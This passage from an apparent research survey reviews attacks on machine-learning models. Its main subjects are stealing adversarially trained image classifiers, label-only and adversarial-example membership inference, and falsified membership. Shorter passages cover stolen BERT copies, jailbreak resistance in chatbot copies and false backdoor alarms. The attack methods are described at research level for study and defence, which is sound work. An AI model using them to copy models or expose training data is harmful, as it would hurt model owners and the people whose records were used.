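| 50,000 | 84.3% | 84.8% | 85.6% | 86.1% | 84.6–87.4% |

The attacker gained most with few queries. In the best case at 25,000 queries, the copy agreed with its target on 78.7% of test images. Reaching the same agreement with the ordinary target would probably have taken about 38,000 queries, judging by linear interpolation between its results, so the attacker saved about a third. Across all three datasets, Khaled and colleagues report gains of up to 1.2 times in accuracy and agreement, with less than three-quarters of the queries. The targets' own accuracies were almost the same, between 96.1% and 96.5% on SVHN, so they do not explain the difference.

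By 50,000 queries the average gain in agreement had shrunk to 1.3 points, and one of the eight copies did slightly worse than the copy of the ordinary target. The gains were also small at a bound of 0.03, which is close to the usual 8/255, ranging from 0.3 to 2.2 points. These figures are doubtful because the results for the two training methods are identical to two decimal places at both 15,000 and 25,000 queries, which suggests a mistake in the published table. Each case has a single figure with no measure of variation between runs, so some of the smaller differences could be chance.

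The defence was also weaker than the one used in most of the literature. Mądry and colleagues' method creates new adversarial examples against the current model at every training step. Khaled and colleagues made theirs in advance, added them to the training set and retrained the model. A network may learn to classify those images correctly without becoming robust to new ones. Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, but here the defended SVHN models were slightly more accurate than the undefended one, so the extra images may have worked partly as ordinary data augmentation. These experiments don't show whether Mądry and colleagues' method makes models easier to steal.

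### A conjecture about uniform answers

Khaled and colleagues do not say why robust targets should be easier to copy. Duddu and colleagues later offered an explanation, which they label a conjecture. An adversarially trained model gives nearly the same answer everywhere in a small region around an image, so the attacker learns about the whole region from one query and needs fewer queries to cover the space.

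This is plausible, but nobody has tested it, and the SVHN results support it only in part. If uniform answers were the whole explanation, one might expect a wider bound to make stealing steadily easier. With 15,000 queries, agreement rose as the bound widened to 0.10 but fell at 0.15, for both training methods. These results are not decisive, because Khaled and colleagues did not measure how uniform the answers were.

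Duddu and colleagues' framework gives little support either. In their survey of earlier work, larger networks are harder to steal, and adversarial training works better in them. That factor alone would suggest that effectively adversarially trained models are harder to steal, but they consider a single factor of this kind too weak for a confident prediction. They also report that overfitted models are harder to steal because they give the attacker worse labels, and adversarial training tends to increase overfitting.

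Another possible explanation is that adversarial training makes the confidence scores more informative. An ordinary classifier often puts nearly all its confidence in one class. If a robust one spreads its confidence more widely, each answer reveals more about how the classes relate. Repeating the experiment with targets that return only labels would help distinguish the two explanations. A smaller gain would suggest that the scores contribute to it, while an unchanged gain would favour the explanation based on uniform answers. *Amulet* (2025), a Python library for measuring how a defence against one attack affects other risks, is designed for this general kind of comparison.

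### Copying the robustness as well

Adversarial training takes more data and computing power than ordinary training, which gives an attacker a reason to steal robustness too. Khaled and colleagues report that copies of robust targets were about as robust as the targets themselves. Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Robust Models with Uncertain Examples*, found almost the opposite. Their target was an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier, and the attacker had 5,000 unlabelled images from the same dataset. A copy trained on the target's labels for these images agreed with the target 81.6% of the time, but its robust accuracy was 1.9%. When the target returned confidence scores instead of labels, the copy's robust accuracy was only 0.4%.

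The two studies' results probably differ because they tested the copies differently. According to Khaled and colleagues' discussion, the adversarial examples in their test were made against the target. A copy can resist those because its weak points are elsewhere. Li, Xu and colleagues attacked the copy itself, which is a stricter test and the one that matters to anyone who plans to use the copy. Their result is therefore better evidence that copying a model through ordinary queries does not copy its robustness.

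They designed a different kind of query to do so. An uncertain example is an input for which the classifier has no clear favourite among the classes. Formally, for some small $\delta$ (here a limit on scores, not a change to an image),

$$\max_k \hat f_k(x) - \min_k \hat f_k(x) \;\le\; \delta$$

With ten classes, the ideal query is an image to which the copy gives a score of 10% for each class. The attacker starts from a real image, adds random noise and uses projected gradient descent to bring the copy's scores closer together, while keeping the image within a bound. The attacker then gets the target's label for the altered image and trains the copy on it. Such images lie near the copy's decision boundary, where the attacker is least sure how the target will label them, so each label helps move the copy's boundary towards the target's.

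The table compares this attack, called BEST, with three alternatives on CIFAR-10. All four attacks used only labels, and the figures are for the copy at the end of training.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Agreement | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 74.1% | 81.6% | 1.9% |
| Images altered in the manner of adversarial examples | 64.0% | 71.4% | 12.1% |
| RSLAD, a distillation method for robust models | 53.4% | 60.5% | 21.1% |
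| Uncertain examples (BEST) | 71.5% | 82.3% | 29.1% |

BEST gave by far the best combination, though its lead in robustness depends on when the attacker stops training. RSLAD's copy reached 28.2% robust accuracy earlier in training, only a percentage point below BEST's highest figure, but then lost a quarter of it. RSLAD's developers designed it for someone with the whole training set and full access to the original model, so a comparison using 5,000 images and query access puts it at a disadvantage.

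In these experiments, several findings about adversarial examples carry over to model stealing. Ordinary training on unaltered images does not produce a robust classifier, even when a robust model supplies the labels. Training on adversarial examples lowers a stolen copy's clean accuracy, as it does an original model's. Robust overfitting, in which robustness on new images declines as training continues, also appears in copies and is a particular risk for a thief with few images. These findings carry over because the thief is training a classifier and faces the same difficulties as any other developer of a robust one.

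The lesson about adaptive attacks also applied to model stealing. PRADA is also the name of a detector that looks for unusual patterns in a user's queries. After 6,180 queries, it could flag every uncertain example. When Li, Xu and colleagues applied random data augmentation to the images before turning them into queries, the detector flagged none.

### Stealing robustness without any real images

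Li, Xu and colleagues had found that attacks without real images gave poor results for robustness. *Data-Free Hard-Label Robustness Stealing Attack* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) soon presented one that worked. The attacker has no photographs and sees only the target's labels. An image generator produces pictures that the current copy assigns to a chosen class, with a penalty for producing too many of one class. The attacker stores all the pictures, draws batches from the store, pushes them towards the copy's decision boundary and queries the target for their labels. The attacker keeps the old pictures because a copy trained only on the latest batch would forget what it had learned from earlier ones.

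On CIFAR-10, the copy had a clean accuracy of 77.9% and a robust accuracy of 39.5% under AutoAttack, compared with 82.6% and 47.9% for the target. The copy therefore had about 94% of the target's clean accuracy and 82% of its robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the copy had a clean accuracy of 51.9% and a robust accuracy of 19.3%, compared with 56.8% and about 27% for the target.

The attack used 38.4 million queries, or 768 for every image in the CIFAR-10 training set. Attacks that steal only accuracy without real images use 20 to 30 million. With half as many queries, the copy lost two to four points of clean accuracy and three to five of robust accuracy. Yuan and colleagues report that the computing time was comparable to that of many forms of adversarial training. An attacker would therefore save the cost of collecting and labelling data, but perhaps not much of the cost of computing.

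Their queries resemble uncertain examples. Instead of pulling the scores $p$ towards an equal split $u$, they maximise the entropy of the scores, $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$. Yuan and colleagues argue that this spreads the queries along all the boundaries, whereas uncertain examples gather where the classes meet. But for $K$ classes, the distance that they say uncertain examples minimise is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,u) = \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{1/K} = \log K - H(p)$$

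Minimising this is mathematically identical to maximising entropy, so any difference between the two objectives' results must come from how the researchers programmed them or from chance. In a smaller experiment, changing the objective raised robust accuracy by only 0.7 points, while removing the bound on how far each image could change raised it by 3.1. The larger gain makes sense, since a thief's queries don't have to look like the original photographs.

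A more robust target did not always produce a more robust copy. Yuan and colleagues also attacked a target trained with a version of adversarial weight perturbation. This target was more robust than the standard adversarially trained target of the same architecture, but its copy was less robust (37.7% compared with 39.5%). With a larger target network, the order reversed. Neither this study nor the main experiments of Li, Xu and colleagues compared robust targets with ordinary ones, so they do not test the claim that robust models are easier to steal.

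### Why the results are hard to compare

The studies of robust targets also gave their attackers very different resources.

| Study | Source of the query images | What the target returns | Architecture of the copy | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khaled and colleagues | Public images of other things | Scores | Different from the target's | Up to 50,000 |
| Li, Xu and colleagues | 5,000 images from the target's dataset | Labels in the main attack | Same or different | The 5,000 images, altered and sent again in later rounds |
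| Yuan and colleagues | A generator | Labels | Same or different | 38.4 million |

Model-stealing attacks are often hard to compare fairly because they assume different things about what the attacker knows. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, examined 47 papers on stealing image classifiers by training a copy. They sorted the attacks into 24 segments, based on four kinds of query data, three kinds of output and whether the copy has the target's architecture. They consider a comparison fair only between attacks in the same segment. A quarter of the segments contain no papers, and more than half contain at most three. The largest contains at most 11 of the 47 papers.

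Sorting the papers this way required guesswork, because few of them define their threat model (the assumptions about what an attacker knows and can do), and some define one that their experiments do not follow. Oliynyk and colleagues had to infer most of the threat models from the experiments. Their categories also depend on judgement. For example, they count unseen images from the target's dataset as original data, which would include the 5,000 images in BEST, but Li, Xu and colleagues describe their attacker as needing only images from the same task domain.

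Results are hard to compare even when papers use the same benchmark. CIFAR-10 appears in 38 of the 47 papers, but the query budgets in the review range from under 10,000 to over a million, and no measure of success appears in every paper. Reported budgets can also mislead, because an attack may stop improving long before it has used all its queries. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) also reports that the success of training a copy varies significantly between scenarios and targets.

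The comparison by Khaled and colleagues is still valid, since they used the same attack and budget on ordinary and robust targets, but their finding has limited scope. They tested only one segment out of 24, an attacker with unrelated images, full confidence scores and a different architecture. An attacker with images from the target's own dataset might gain less from uniform answers, because those queries already cover the regions that matter. An attacker who sees only labels would lose any benefit from more informative scores. That adversarial training makes models easier to steal is therefore a reasonable hypothesis with some support in one setting. It is much less secure than the corresponding claim about membership inference, which has held up in retests with a stronger attack.

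### Copies of language models

There is even less evidence for language models, although attackers can copy them. Khaled and colleagues describe an attack on BERT, an early language model that developers adapt to tasks such as classifying text. The attacker sent it sequences of random words and trained a copy on the answers. Oliynyk and colleagues note later attacks on large language models, but they call the work outside image classification "rather scattered" and not yet developed enough for general conclusions about how to evaluate it.

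The nearest evidence on robustness comes from compression, in which developers make smaller versions of their own models. *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning* (2023) studied BERT-like models compressed by distillation or by pruning, which removes parts of a network. The smaller models performed about as well as the originals on familiar data but were significantly less robust on data from other sources. The stolen image classifiers similarly kept their clean accuracy but lost their robustness. However, the compressed models were not stolen, and robustness to unfamiliar data is different from robustness to adversarial examples.

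The methods for stealing robustness would also need changes to work on chatbots that write free text. An uncertain example balances a classifier's scores across a fixed list of classes, which these chatbots don't have. Agreement is harder to define too, because two differently worded answers can both be correct.

For a chatbot, the closest counterpart to adversarial robustness is resistance to jailbreaks, which Wang and Luan describe as adversarial inputs that bypass a model's safety mechanisms. If the image results carry over to chatbots, a copy trained only on answers to ordinary questions could acquire much of the target's ability but little of this resistance. To test this guess, researchers would have to design jailbreaks against the copy itself, since prompts that fail against the target might fail against the copy for unrelated reasons.

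## Attacks built out of other attacks

A search for adversarial examples produces a misclassified image and also measures how far the original image was from the model's decision boundary. That distance is a clue to whether the original was in the training data. Attackers and defenders have borrowed each other's tools in several similar ways. These shared tools are a different kind of evidence from the experiments on defences. Two attacks that use the same tool probably exploit the same feature of a model but may still need different defences.

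### Membership from labels alone

Many membership attacks use confidence scores, so an obvious defence is to return only the predicted label. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) and *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* (Li and Zhang, 2020) describe attacks that get around this defence by measuring how much they must alter an image before its predicted label changes. A model is usually more confident on its training images, so those images should need a larger alteration.

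For a logistic regression with weights $w$ and confidence $p$, the distance to the boundary and the confidence contain exactly the same information:

$$\text{distance} = \frac{1}{\|w\|}\,\left|\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right|$$

If the weight vector has a norm of 4, a confidence of 98% corresponds to a distance of 0.97 from the boundary, and a confidence of 73% to 0.25. A neural network's boundary is curved, but Choquette-Choo and colleagues expected a similar relationship because networks behave almost linearly close to the data.

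They measured the distance with HopSkipJump, which needs only the model's labels and is a relative of the boundary attack that Boenisch and colleagues ran on private models. The attacker guesses "member" if the smallest change found that alters the label is larger than a threshold, which shadow models help to set. An image that the model already misclassifies has a distance of zero.

Here is an invented example with a threshold of 1.0:

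| Image | In the training data? | Distance | Guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 1.9 | Member |
| B | Yes | 1.3 | Member |
| C | Yes | 0.7 | Non-member |
| D | No | 0.9 | Non-member |
| E | No | 0.4 | Non-member |
| F | No | 0 (misclassified) | Non-member |

The attack gets five of the six right. The simpler rule of guessing "member" whenever the model's label is correct gets four right, because it wrongly labels D and E as members.

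Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that the method did at least as well as an attack that used all the confidence scores when they tested both on CIFAR-10 models trained on 100 to 10,000 images. Adding random noise many times and counting how often the label stayed the same gives a cruder estimate of the distance. On data other than images, this version came within four percentage points of the confidence-based attack, using 10,000 queries.

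These scores are averages, and the models were small and heavily overfitted. All the attacks became weaker as the training set grew. According to *OSLO* (2024), label-only attacks typically need many queries and struggle to find many members at low false-positive rates. One reason, according to *Membership inference attack with relative decision boundary distance* (2023), is that some images are easy and lie far from the boundary whether or not the model has seen them. If the example also included G, a very clear photograph of a ship that was not in the training data, and G lay at a distance of 1.5, the attacker would have to raise the threshold above 1.5 to avoid mistaking it for a member, and would then find only A. LiRA deals with the same problem by testing each record separately.

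### Is the distance more informative than the loss?

An attacker who has the model's parameters can search for adversarial examples much more efficiently. *Leveraging Adversarial Examples to Quantify Membership Information Leakage* (Del Grosso, Jalalzai and colleagues, 2022) did this with an improved form of projected gradient descent on four publicly available CIFAR-100 classifiers. It used the size of the change to each image as the membership score and compared the results with other attacks. The table gives the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member, which is 50% for guessing.

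| Attack | What the attacker needs | AlexNet | ResNet | ResNeXt | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Confidence scores | 76.7% | 58.7% | 72.6% | 70.9% |
| Size of the adversarial change | Parameters | 84.4% | 84.5% | 89.2% | 82.8% |
| Classifier trained on the network's internal signals | Parameters and some known members | 57.9% | 96.6% | 93.6% | 99.2% |

The size of the change was the best score for an attacker who knew no members, but an attacker who knew some could do better on three of the four models.

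An attack with an AUC above 80% can still mistake many non-members for members. At the threshold that gave the best accuracy, the attack wrongly flagged between 20% and 33% of non-members. On AlexNet, it flagged about 91% of members and 21% of non-members. At those rates, if one candidate in ten were a member, about two-thirds of the flagged images would be non-members.

*Privacy Leaks by Adversaries* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2026) counts the steps the search takes instead of measuring how far it travels. With access to the parameters, the attack reached an AUC of 96.1% on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, compared with 88.4% for the distance and 89.2% for the loss. This was the paper's most favourable result. In the other eleven combinations of model and dataset, the step count ranged from 1.5 points worse than the loss to 6.4 points better. When the attacker saw only labels, counting steps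 and measuring distance performed about equally well, with differences of −0.7 to 2.8 points. This is unsurprising, since a search that moves in small steps usually needs more of them to cover a longer distance.

Their results also cast doubt on the large advantage that Del Grosso and colleagues found for distance over loss. On all four of Xue and colleagues' CIFAR-100 models, distance did worse than loss, by 0.9 to 6.9 points. The two teams trained or obtained their models differently, and they also measured different things. Del Grosso and colleagues looked for a change that made the model confidently wrong, which can lie well beyond the boundary. The equation for logistic regression suggests a tie between distance and loss, and the later results are closer to that.

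Xue and colleagues left LiRA out of the comparison because their method needs no shadow models. In an earlier version of the paper, they report that the label-only search took about 3.8 seconds per image and that training one shadow model took half an hour, so an attacker could test roughly 480 images in the time needed to train one shadow model. This speed makes the method attractive for a quick check, but it doesn't show that the method finds the members LiRA would find.

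Ali, Qayyum and colleagues (2023) combined the two approaches in *Membership Inference Attacks on DNNs using Adversarial Perturbations*. They trained shadow models with and without each record, then searched for a small alteration to the record that made the two groups of models differ as much as possible. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the attack flagged 6% of members on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. A version of LiRA that needs less compute, because it trains only models without the record, flagged 2% and 0%. On CIFAR-10 the new attack only matched that version of LiRA. The adversarial search therefore helped most where the models overfitted little and the usual signal was weak. Even there, if one candidate in ten were a member, only about 40% of the flagged records would be members.

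### Falsified membership

An auditor can use membership inference to check whether a company trained a model on somebody's pictures. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models*, found that whoever supplies the pictures can rig the test. They reversed the search used in evasion, so that it raises the model's confidence $p_y$ in the correct label $y$:

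$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \; p_y(x+\delta)$$

An image can be altered so that it looks the same to a person, but the model becomes so confident about it that an auditor mistakes it for a training image. This alteration works against several membership inference attacks, including LiRA, because their scores all tend to rise with the model's confidence.

Gao and colleagues mixed true members with an equal number of falsified ones, altered by at most 4/255. They set the auditor's threshold so that the share of true members rejected equalled the share of fakes accepted. This error rate was 87.6% on CIFAR-10 and 59.8% on CIFAR-100. Guessing would give 50%, so the fakes looked more like members to the auditor than the true members did.

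The technique carried over with almost no modification. Reversing projected gradient descent gave an error rate of 86.8% on CIFAR-10, less than a percentage point below their specially tuned search. Their main version requires the model's parameters, but they expect existing query-only searches to work too.

They also propose a way to detect the fakes. The search stops where the model's confidence is very high and barely changes with the input, so the gradient there is usually smaller than at a real training image. An auditor can multiply the membership score by a weight that shrinks when the gradient is small. This helped in their tests, and they argue that a forger who tries to keep the gradient large has to accept a less convincing fake. The detector still needs independent testing, because inventors' own tests of defences against adversarial examples have often proved too weak. The auditor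 also needs the model's parameters, or extra queries to estimate the gradient.

### Stolen copies as tools and as evidence

Model stealing can help other attacks, for example by supplying a copy of the target model on which to prepare adversarial examples. In a 2026 framework for attackers who work together, Duddu and colleagues conclude from earlier work that these examples transfer better when the copy's answers and architecture are closer to the original's. Searching for adversarial examples can also help model stealing. An attacker who searches by trial and error usually throws away the failed queries, but someone else could use them as labelled examples to train a copy. Duddu and colleagues suggest that attackers might sell records of these queries or share the cost of collecting them.

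A copy can also reveal membership. Li and Zhang's second attack had the target label a set of similar images, trained a local model on those labels and then measured the local model's loss on each candidate. The local model was not trained on any of the target's training images, yet its loss tended to be lower on them than on other images. Against one CIFAR-10 model, the attack had an AUC of 94%, compared with 81.5% for guessing "member" whenever the target's label was correct. The 81.5% implies that the target was 63 percentage points more accurate on training images than on new ones, so it was extremely overfitted. On CIFAR-100 and a set of face photographs, where the attacker had relatively less data, the attack did no better than the simple guessing rule.

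The owner of a model could use the same transfer to detect theft. The owner would prepare adversarial examples that fool the original and its copies, but not models trained independently. A suspect model that makes the same unusual mistakes is then probably a copy. These fingerprints depend on the copy having the original's weak points, and a thief can remove many of those by using adversarial training to make the copy robust. This may make the copy less accurate, as in the experiments of Li, Xu and colleagues, but the owner cannot rely on that to deter a thief.

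### Which combinations help, and by how much

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) systematically tested four pairs of attacks in *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions*. Three pairs involve attribute inference, property inference or both. Attribute inference means guessing something about one record that the model was not meant to predict, such as a person's ethnicity. Property inference means guessing a fact about the training set as a whole, such as the proportion of women. The table gives the share of correct guesses for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, where the characteristic was whether an image shows an animal.

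| Helping attack | Main attack | Main attack alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | Membership inference | 66.4% | 85.1% |
| Adversarial examples | Property inference | 89.0% | 96.0% |
| Property inference | Attribute inference | 50.0% | 89.4% |
| Property inference | Membership inference | 63.1% | 66.9% |

The largest gain is the least impressive, because attribute inference alone did no better than guessing there. The attacker had trained it on unbalanced data and could correct the balance after learning the proportion of animals. With a different network, DenseNet, attribute inference was right 91.1% of the time without this information and 92.9% with it.

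Liu and colleagues added each image's distance to its adversarial example as an input to an existing membership attack. For an attacker with the model's parameters and part of its training data, this raised the share of members flagged from 0.1% to 49% on photographs of places, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If the result holds, this distance would be one of the most dangerous membership signals known. But the result is far out of line with the many false positives that Del Grosso and colleagues found, so it needs independent confirmation.

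Duddu and colleagues collected 40 papers in which one attack helps another, 28 of them about poisoning. They listed what each attack produces and needs. Model stealing, for example, produces a working copy of the model, and reconstruction produces records that resemble the training data. They predicted that combining two attacks will help an attacker if one produces something the other needs, and they tested five predictions that earlier work had not covered.

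| Helping attack | Main attack | Data and measure | Alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model stealing | Property inference | CelebA, share of right guesses | 70.0% | 99.0% |
| Data reconstruction | Property inference | CelebA, share of right guesses | 63.4% | 87.7% |
| Data reconstruction | Attribute inference | CelebA, AUC | 69.3% | 74.0% |
| Data reconstruction | Membership inference | CIFAR-10, members flagged at a 1% false-positive rate | 1.5% | 3.5% |
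| Poisoning | Model stealing | CIFAR-10, agreement of the copy | 89.6% | 84.4% |

All five results went in the predicted direction, including the last, where poisoning was expected to interfere. The evidence is strongest for property inference. With shadow models copied from the target, the attacker could almost always tell whether a training set was 45% or 55% one sex, and was right 98.0% of the time even when the copies had a different architecture.

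The gains for membership inference are much less certain. The test set had 1,000 members, so an increase from 1.5% to 3.5% is 20 more images. On CIFAR-100, the best increase was from 2.5% to 2.8%, or three images. Using more reconstructed records eventually made the attack worse, probably because the reconstructions were inexact. To make the reconstructions, the attacker also needed access to the target's gradients, which few outsiders have.

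Poisoning made the target model itself less accurate, which explains the copy's low accuracy more simply than the hypothesis Duddu and colleagues tested. They expected poisoned data to contain more rare cases that a copy would fail to learn. With 5% of the training data poisoned, the target's accuracy fell from 87.4% to 78.2%, and the copy's was 78.9%. The fall in agreement between copy and target is better evidence that poisoning interferes with model stealing, but with only 2,500 queries agreement did not fall.

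None of these five tests includes evasion, although the framework predicts that it can both help and benefit from most of the other attacks. A supporting attack is also useful only if it provides something the attacker lacks, so stealing a copy of the model doesn't help an attacker who already has its parameters.

### One boundary, different defences

Evasion is easy when inputs lie close to the decision boundary, whereas membership inference is easy when members and non-members lie at different distances from it. A defence can therefore make one attack harder and the other easier.

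In the example of images A to F, suppose adversarial training moves the boundary 1.0 further from A, B and C, which are in the training data, and 0.3 further from D and E. The model still misclassifies F. Five of the six images are now harder to turn into adversarial examples. But every member is now at least 1.7 from the boundary and every non-member is at most 1.2 from it, so a threshold of 1.5 correctly separates members from non-members. This pattern explains the extra leakage from adversarially trained models.

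A defence against membership inference may also leave the model's decision boundary unchanged. Many membership inference attacks use a classifier that takes the target model's confidence scores and predicts "member" or "non-member". Small changes to its input can fool this classifier, like any other, so MemGuard, a defence from 2019, turns the scores into adversarial examples by adding carefully chosen noise before the user sees them. The noise never changes which label has the highest score. For example, scores of 97%, 2% and 1% might become 80%, 15% and 5%.

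MemGuard works against attacks that read the confidence scores, but an attacker who measures distance to the decision boundary uses only the labels, which MemGuard doesn't change. Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that it left the success of their attack almost unchanged. They call such defences confidence masking, after the gradient masking that makes some models look robust to adversarial examples. In both cases the defence hides the signal that one attack uses but leaves the weakness in place. Of the defences they tested, only differential privacy and a strong penalty on large weights reduced the leak meaningfully.

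Liu and colleagues report that adversarial examples can partly bypass differential privacy too. For one set of private CIFAR-10 models, adding the distance raised the accuracy of membership inference from 52.9% to 65.9%. This is consistent with the formal guarantee, because they used epsilons of 10 to 50, and even at 10 the guarantee permits almost perfect inference. The share of members flagged at a false-positive rate of 0.1% rose only from 0.1% to 0.4%. The attack may also not have been detecting membership at all. The private models were more accurate on test images than on training images (40.2% against 33.6% at an epsilon of 20), so the two sets may have differed in some other way that the attack picked up.

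Differential privacy limits only the influence of single records, so it does not guarantee that general facts about a training set stay hidden. It still affected how much adversarial examples helped property inference. At an epsilon of 10, adding them raised the attack's accuracy from 74% to 79% on CelebA but lowered it from 89% to 61% on CIFAR-10 and from 83% to 67% on the photographs of places. The private models for the last two datasets misclassified most of their test images, so the distance to their decision boundaries was probably mostly noise.

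## Studies that compare several attacks on the same models

Attacks that share tools may not succeed against the same models. Researchers can test this by running several attacks on one set of models and checking whether a model that is weak against one is also weak against the others. The main studies of this kind focus on membership inference and model stealing. Most omit evasion or cover it only briefly, so they provide little direct evidence on whether findings about adversarial examples carry over.

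### Four attacks on twenty classifiers

In *ML-Doctor*, Liu, Wen and colleagues (2021) trained five network architectures on each of four image datasets: Fashion-MNIST, UTKFace (faces, labelled by race), CelebA (faces, labelled by make-up, smile and open mouth) and STL10 (animals and vehicles). They split each dataset into four equal parts, two for the target model and two for the attacker. They attacked all 20 models with membership inference, model inversion, attribute inference and model stealing.

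The table shows the results for the simplest architecture, a small network with four layers. The accuracy gap is the difference in accuracy between training and test images.

| Dataset | Accuracy gap, in points | Membership inference, right guesses | Agreement of the stolen copy | Inversion accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 9.7 | 55.9% | 93.2% | 58.6% |
| UTKFace | 18.2 | 62.6% | 90.7% | 91.2% |
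| CelebA | 29.3 | 64.5% | 80.3% | 69.3% |
| STL10 | 48.3 | 77.4% | 66.3% | 35.3% |

Membership inference worked better on more overfitted models, while model stealing worked worse. Across all 20 models, the correlation between the two attacks' success was −0.821. Liu, Wen and colleagues explain that an overfitted model treats its training images differently from new ones, which helps membership inference. Much of its behaviour also depends on those particular images, so it is harder to copy for an attacker who doesn't have them, as is usually the case. Model inversion tended to work better on less overfitted models, except on Fashion-MNIST, where the attacker's image generator may have caused the different result. Attribute inference had no clear relation to overfitting.

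The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. All 20 models classified 100% of their training images correctly, so the accuracy gap is the error rate on test images, which depends mostly on the dataset. The four rows of the table, which share a single architecture, give a correlation of −0.96 on their own. The 20 models therefore amount to little more than four observations, and the four datasets differ in other ways too. The STL10 models had about 3,250 training images and the thief had about as many to send as queries, whereas for CelebA both had about 50,000.

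A smaller experiment avoids this problem. Liu, Wen and colleagues attacked models trained on UTKFace and CelebA after different numbers of epochs (passes through the training data). Between 10 and 100 epochs, membership inference became more successful and model stealing less so. Because the data and architecture stayed the same, the longer training itself seems to have caused both changes.

They also found that an attacker who queried the target with some of its own training images got a worse copy than one who used new images. On STL10, the first copy agreed with the target 52.5% of the time and the second 66.3%. They suggest that the target is overconfident on its training images, so its scores on them contain less information. This would fit the idea that adversarially trained models are easier to copy because they give more informative scores. But the attacker with the training images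 also had 30% fewer images, which could explain part of the difference.

A defence that worked against one attack often did little against another. The next table shows the effect of differentially private training on the same small network.

| Dataset and epsilon | Test accuracy | Membership inference | Inversion accuracy | Agreement of the stolen copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, 8.4 | 90.3% → 83.0% | 55.9% → 50.0% | 58.6% → 52.0% | 93.2% → 92.8% |
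| UTKFace, 9.6 | 81.8% → 69.8% | 62.6% → 50.0% | 91.2% → 81.4% | 90.7% → 84.5% |
| CelebA, 5.1 | 70.6% → 65.4% | 64.5% → 50.0% | 69.3% → 64.0% | 80.3% → 90.3% |
| STL10, 8.8 | 51.6% → 34.7% | 77.4% → 50.1% | 35.3% → 20.9% | 66.3% → 50.1% |

Private training made membership inference no better than guessing, at least on average, and usually made inversion only a little harder. It had no consistent effect on stealing, and it made the CelebA model easier to copy. Liu, Wen and colleagues also tried distilling a large network into a smaller one. This reduced the success of membership inference less than private training did, and hardly affected how well the other attacks worked.

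### Models that other people trained

Researchers who study attacks usually train the target models themselves, often without trying hard to make them accurate. On CIFAR-100, the targets in well-known papers on membership inference and model stealing averaged 69.0% accuracy, compared with 78.5% for public models. *SecurityNet* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) therefore collected 910 public image classifiers. Of these, 665 were benchmark models, mostly built to be as accurate as possible, and 245 came from security papers, most of them about adversarial examples.

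Zhang and colleagues tried to steal 389 of the benchmark models. On any one dataset, more accurate targets produced less accurate copies, with a correlation of −0.69 on CIFAR-10 and −0.84 on ImageNet. This is compatible with *ML-Doctor*, in which the most accurate models were the easiest to copy, because *ML-Doctor* mainly compares datasets. Between datasets, they found the same pattern as *ML-Doctor*. On average, copies reached 95% of the target's accuracy on SVHN, 80% on CIFAR-10 and 50% on ImageNet. An accurate model is therefore easier to steal if its accuracy comes from an easy task, but harder to steal if its accuracy comes from being more sophisticated.

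The model-stealing attack that Zhang and colleagues used may have been unusually weak, though. On CIFAR-10, the attacker had half of the target's training images and all the confidence scores, yet the copies averaged less than 80% accuracy. Li, Xu and colleagues copied an adversarially trained model with 74% accuracy using only 5,000 images and no confidence scores. When Zhang and colleagues used a larger network for the copies, the copies became worse by an average of 29% on CIFAR-10 and 47% on CIFAR-100, although earlier work had found that larger copies do better. By default, Zhang and colleagues trained the copies for only 30 epochs, so some of these failures could be due to poor training of the copy rather than resistance in the target.

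Membership inference was much less successful on these models than on researchers' own models. The average AUC was about 56.5% on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, where guessing gives 50%. It was above 80% for almost all models trained on CUB-200-2011, a dataset of bird species with few photographs of each. Overfitting still helped the attacker, but the correlation within a single dataset was weak (0.20 on CIFAR-10 and 0.25 on ImageNet). The strong correlation in *ML-Doctor* is therefore probably due in large part to differences between its datasets.

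The models from security papers behaved differently. On CIFAR-10 they fell into two groups by accuracy. In the less accurate group, many copies agreed closely with their targets, and the copy's accuracy rose with the target's (a correlation of 0.998). These targets also seemed less vulnerable to membership inference than benchmark models that overfitted equally. Zhang and colleagues attribute both differences to inadequate training, but the comparison does not distinguish this from the effects of adversarial training, which also lowers clean accuracy. Many models from papers on adversarial examples probably had adversarial training. If adversarially trained models make up most of the less accurate group, its high agreement would support the finding of Khaled and colleagues that robust models are easier to copy.

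Neural Cleanse is a defence that detects backdoors, hidden triggers that an attacker plants by poisoning. It raised an alarm for 20.9% of the public CIFAR-10 models in the benchmark and 13.7% of the SVHN ones, far higher rates than its inventors had reported for their own models. Zhang and colleagues inspected the supposed triggers and concluded that all of them were false alarms.

### Are the most useful records the most exposed?

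Vulnerability also varies between records within a single model. Wen, Backes and Zhang (2024), in *Understanding Data Importance in Machine Learning Attacks*, ranked training images by how much they contribute to accuracy, then compared how five attacks treat the top and the bottom of the ranking. They measured importance with the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. For a record $z$ in a training set $D$ of $N$ records, it is

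$$v(z) \;\propto\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{S \subseteq D\setminus\{z\}} \binom{N-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big[U(S\cup\{z\}) - U(S)\big]$$

where $U(S)$ is the accuracy of a model trained only on the records in $S$. The formula averages the gain from adding the record over smaller training sets of every size. Computing it exactly would mean training a model on every possible subset, so they used a fast approximation based on each image's nearest neighbours.

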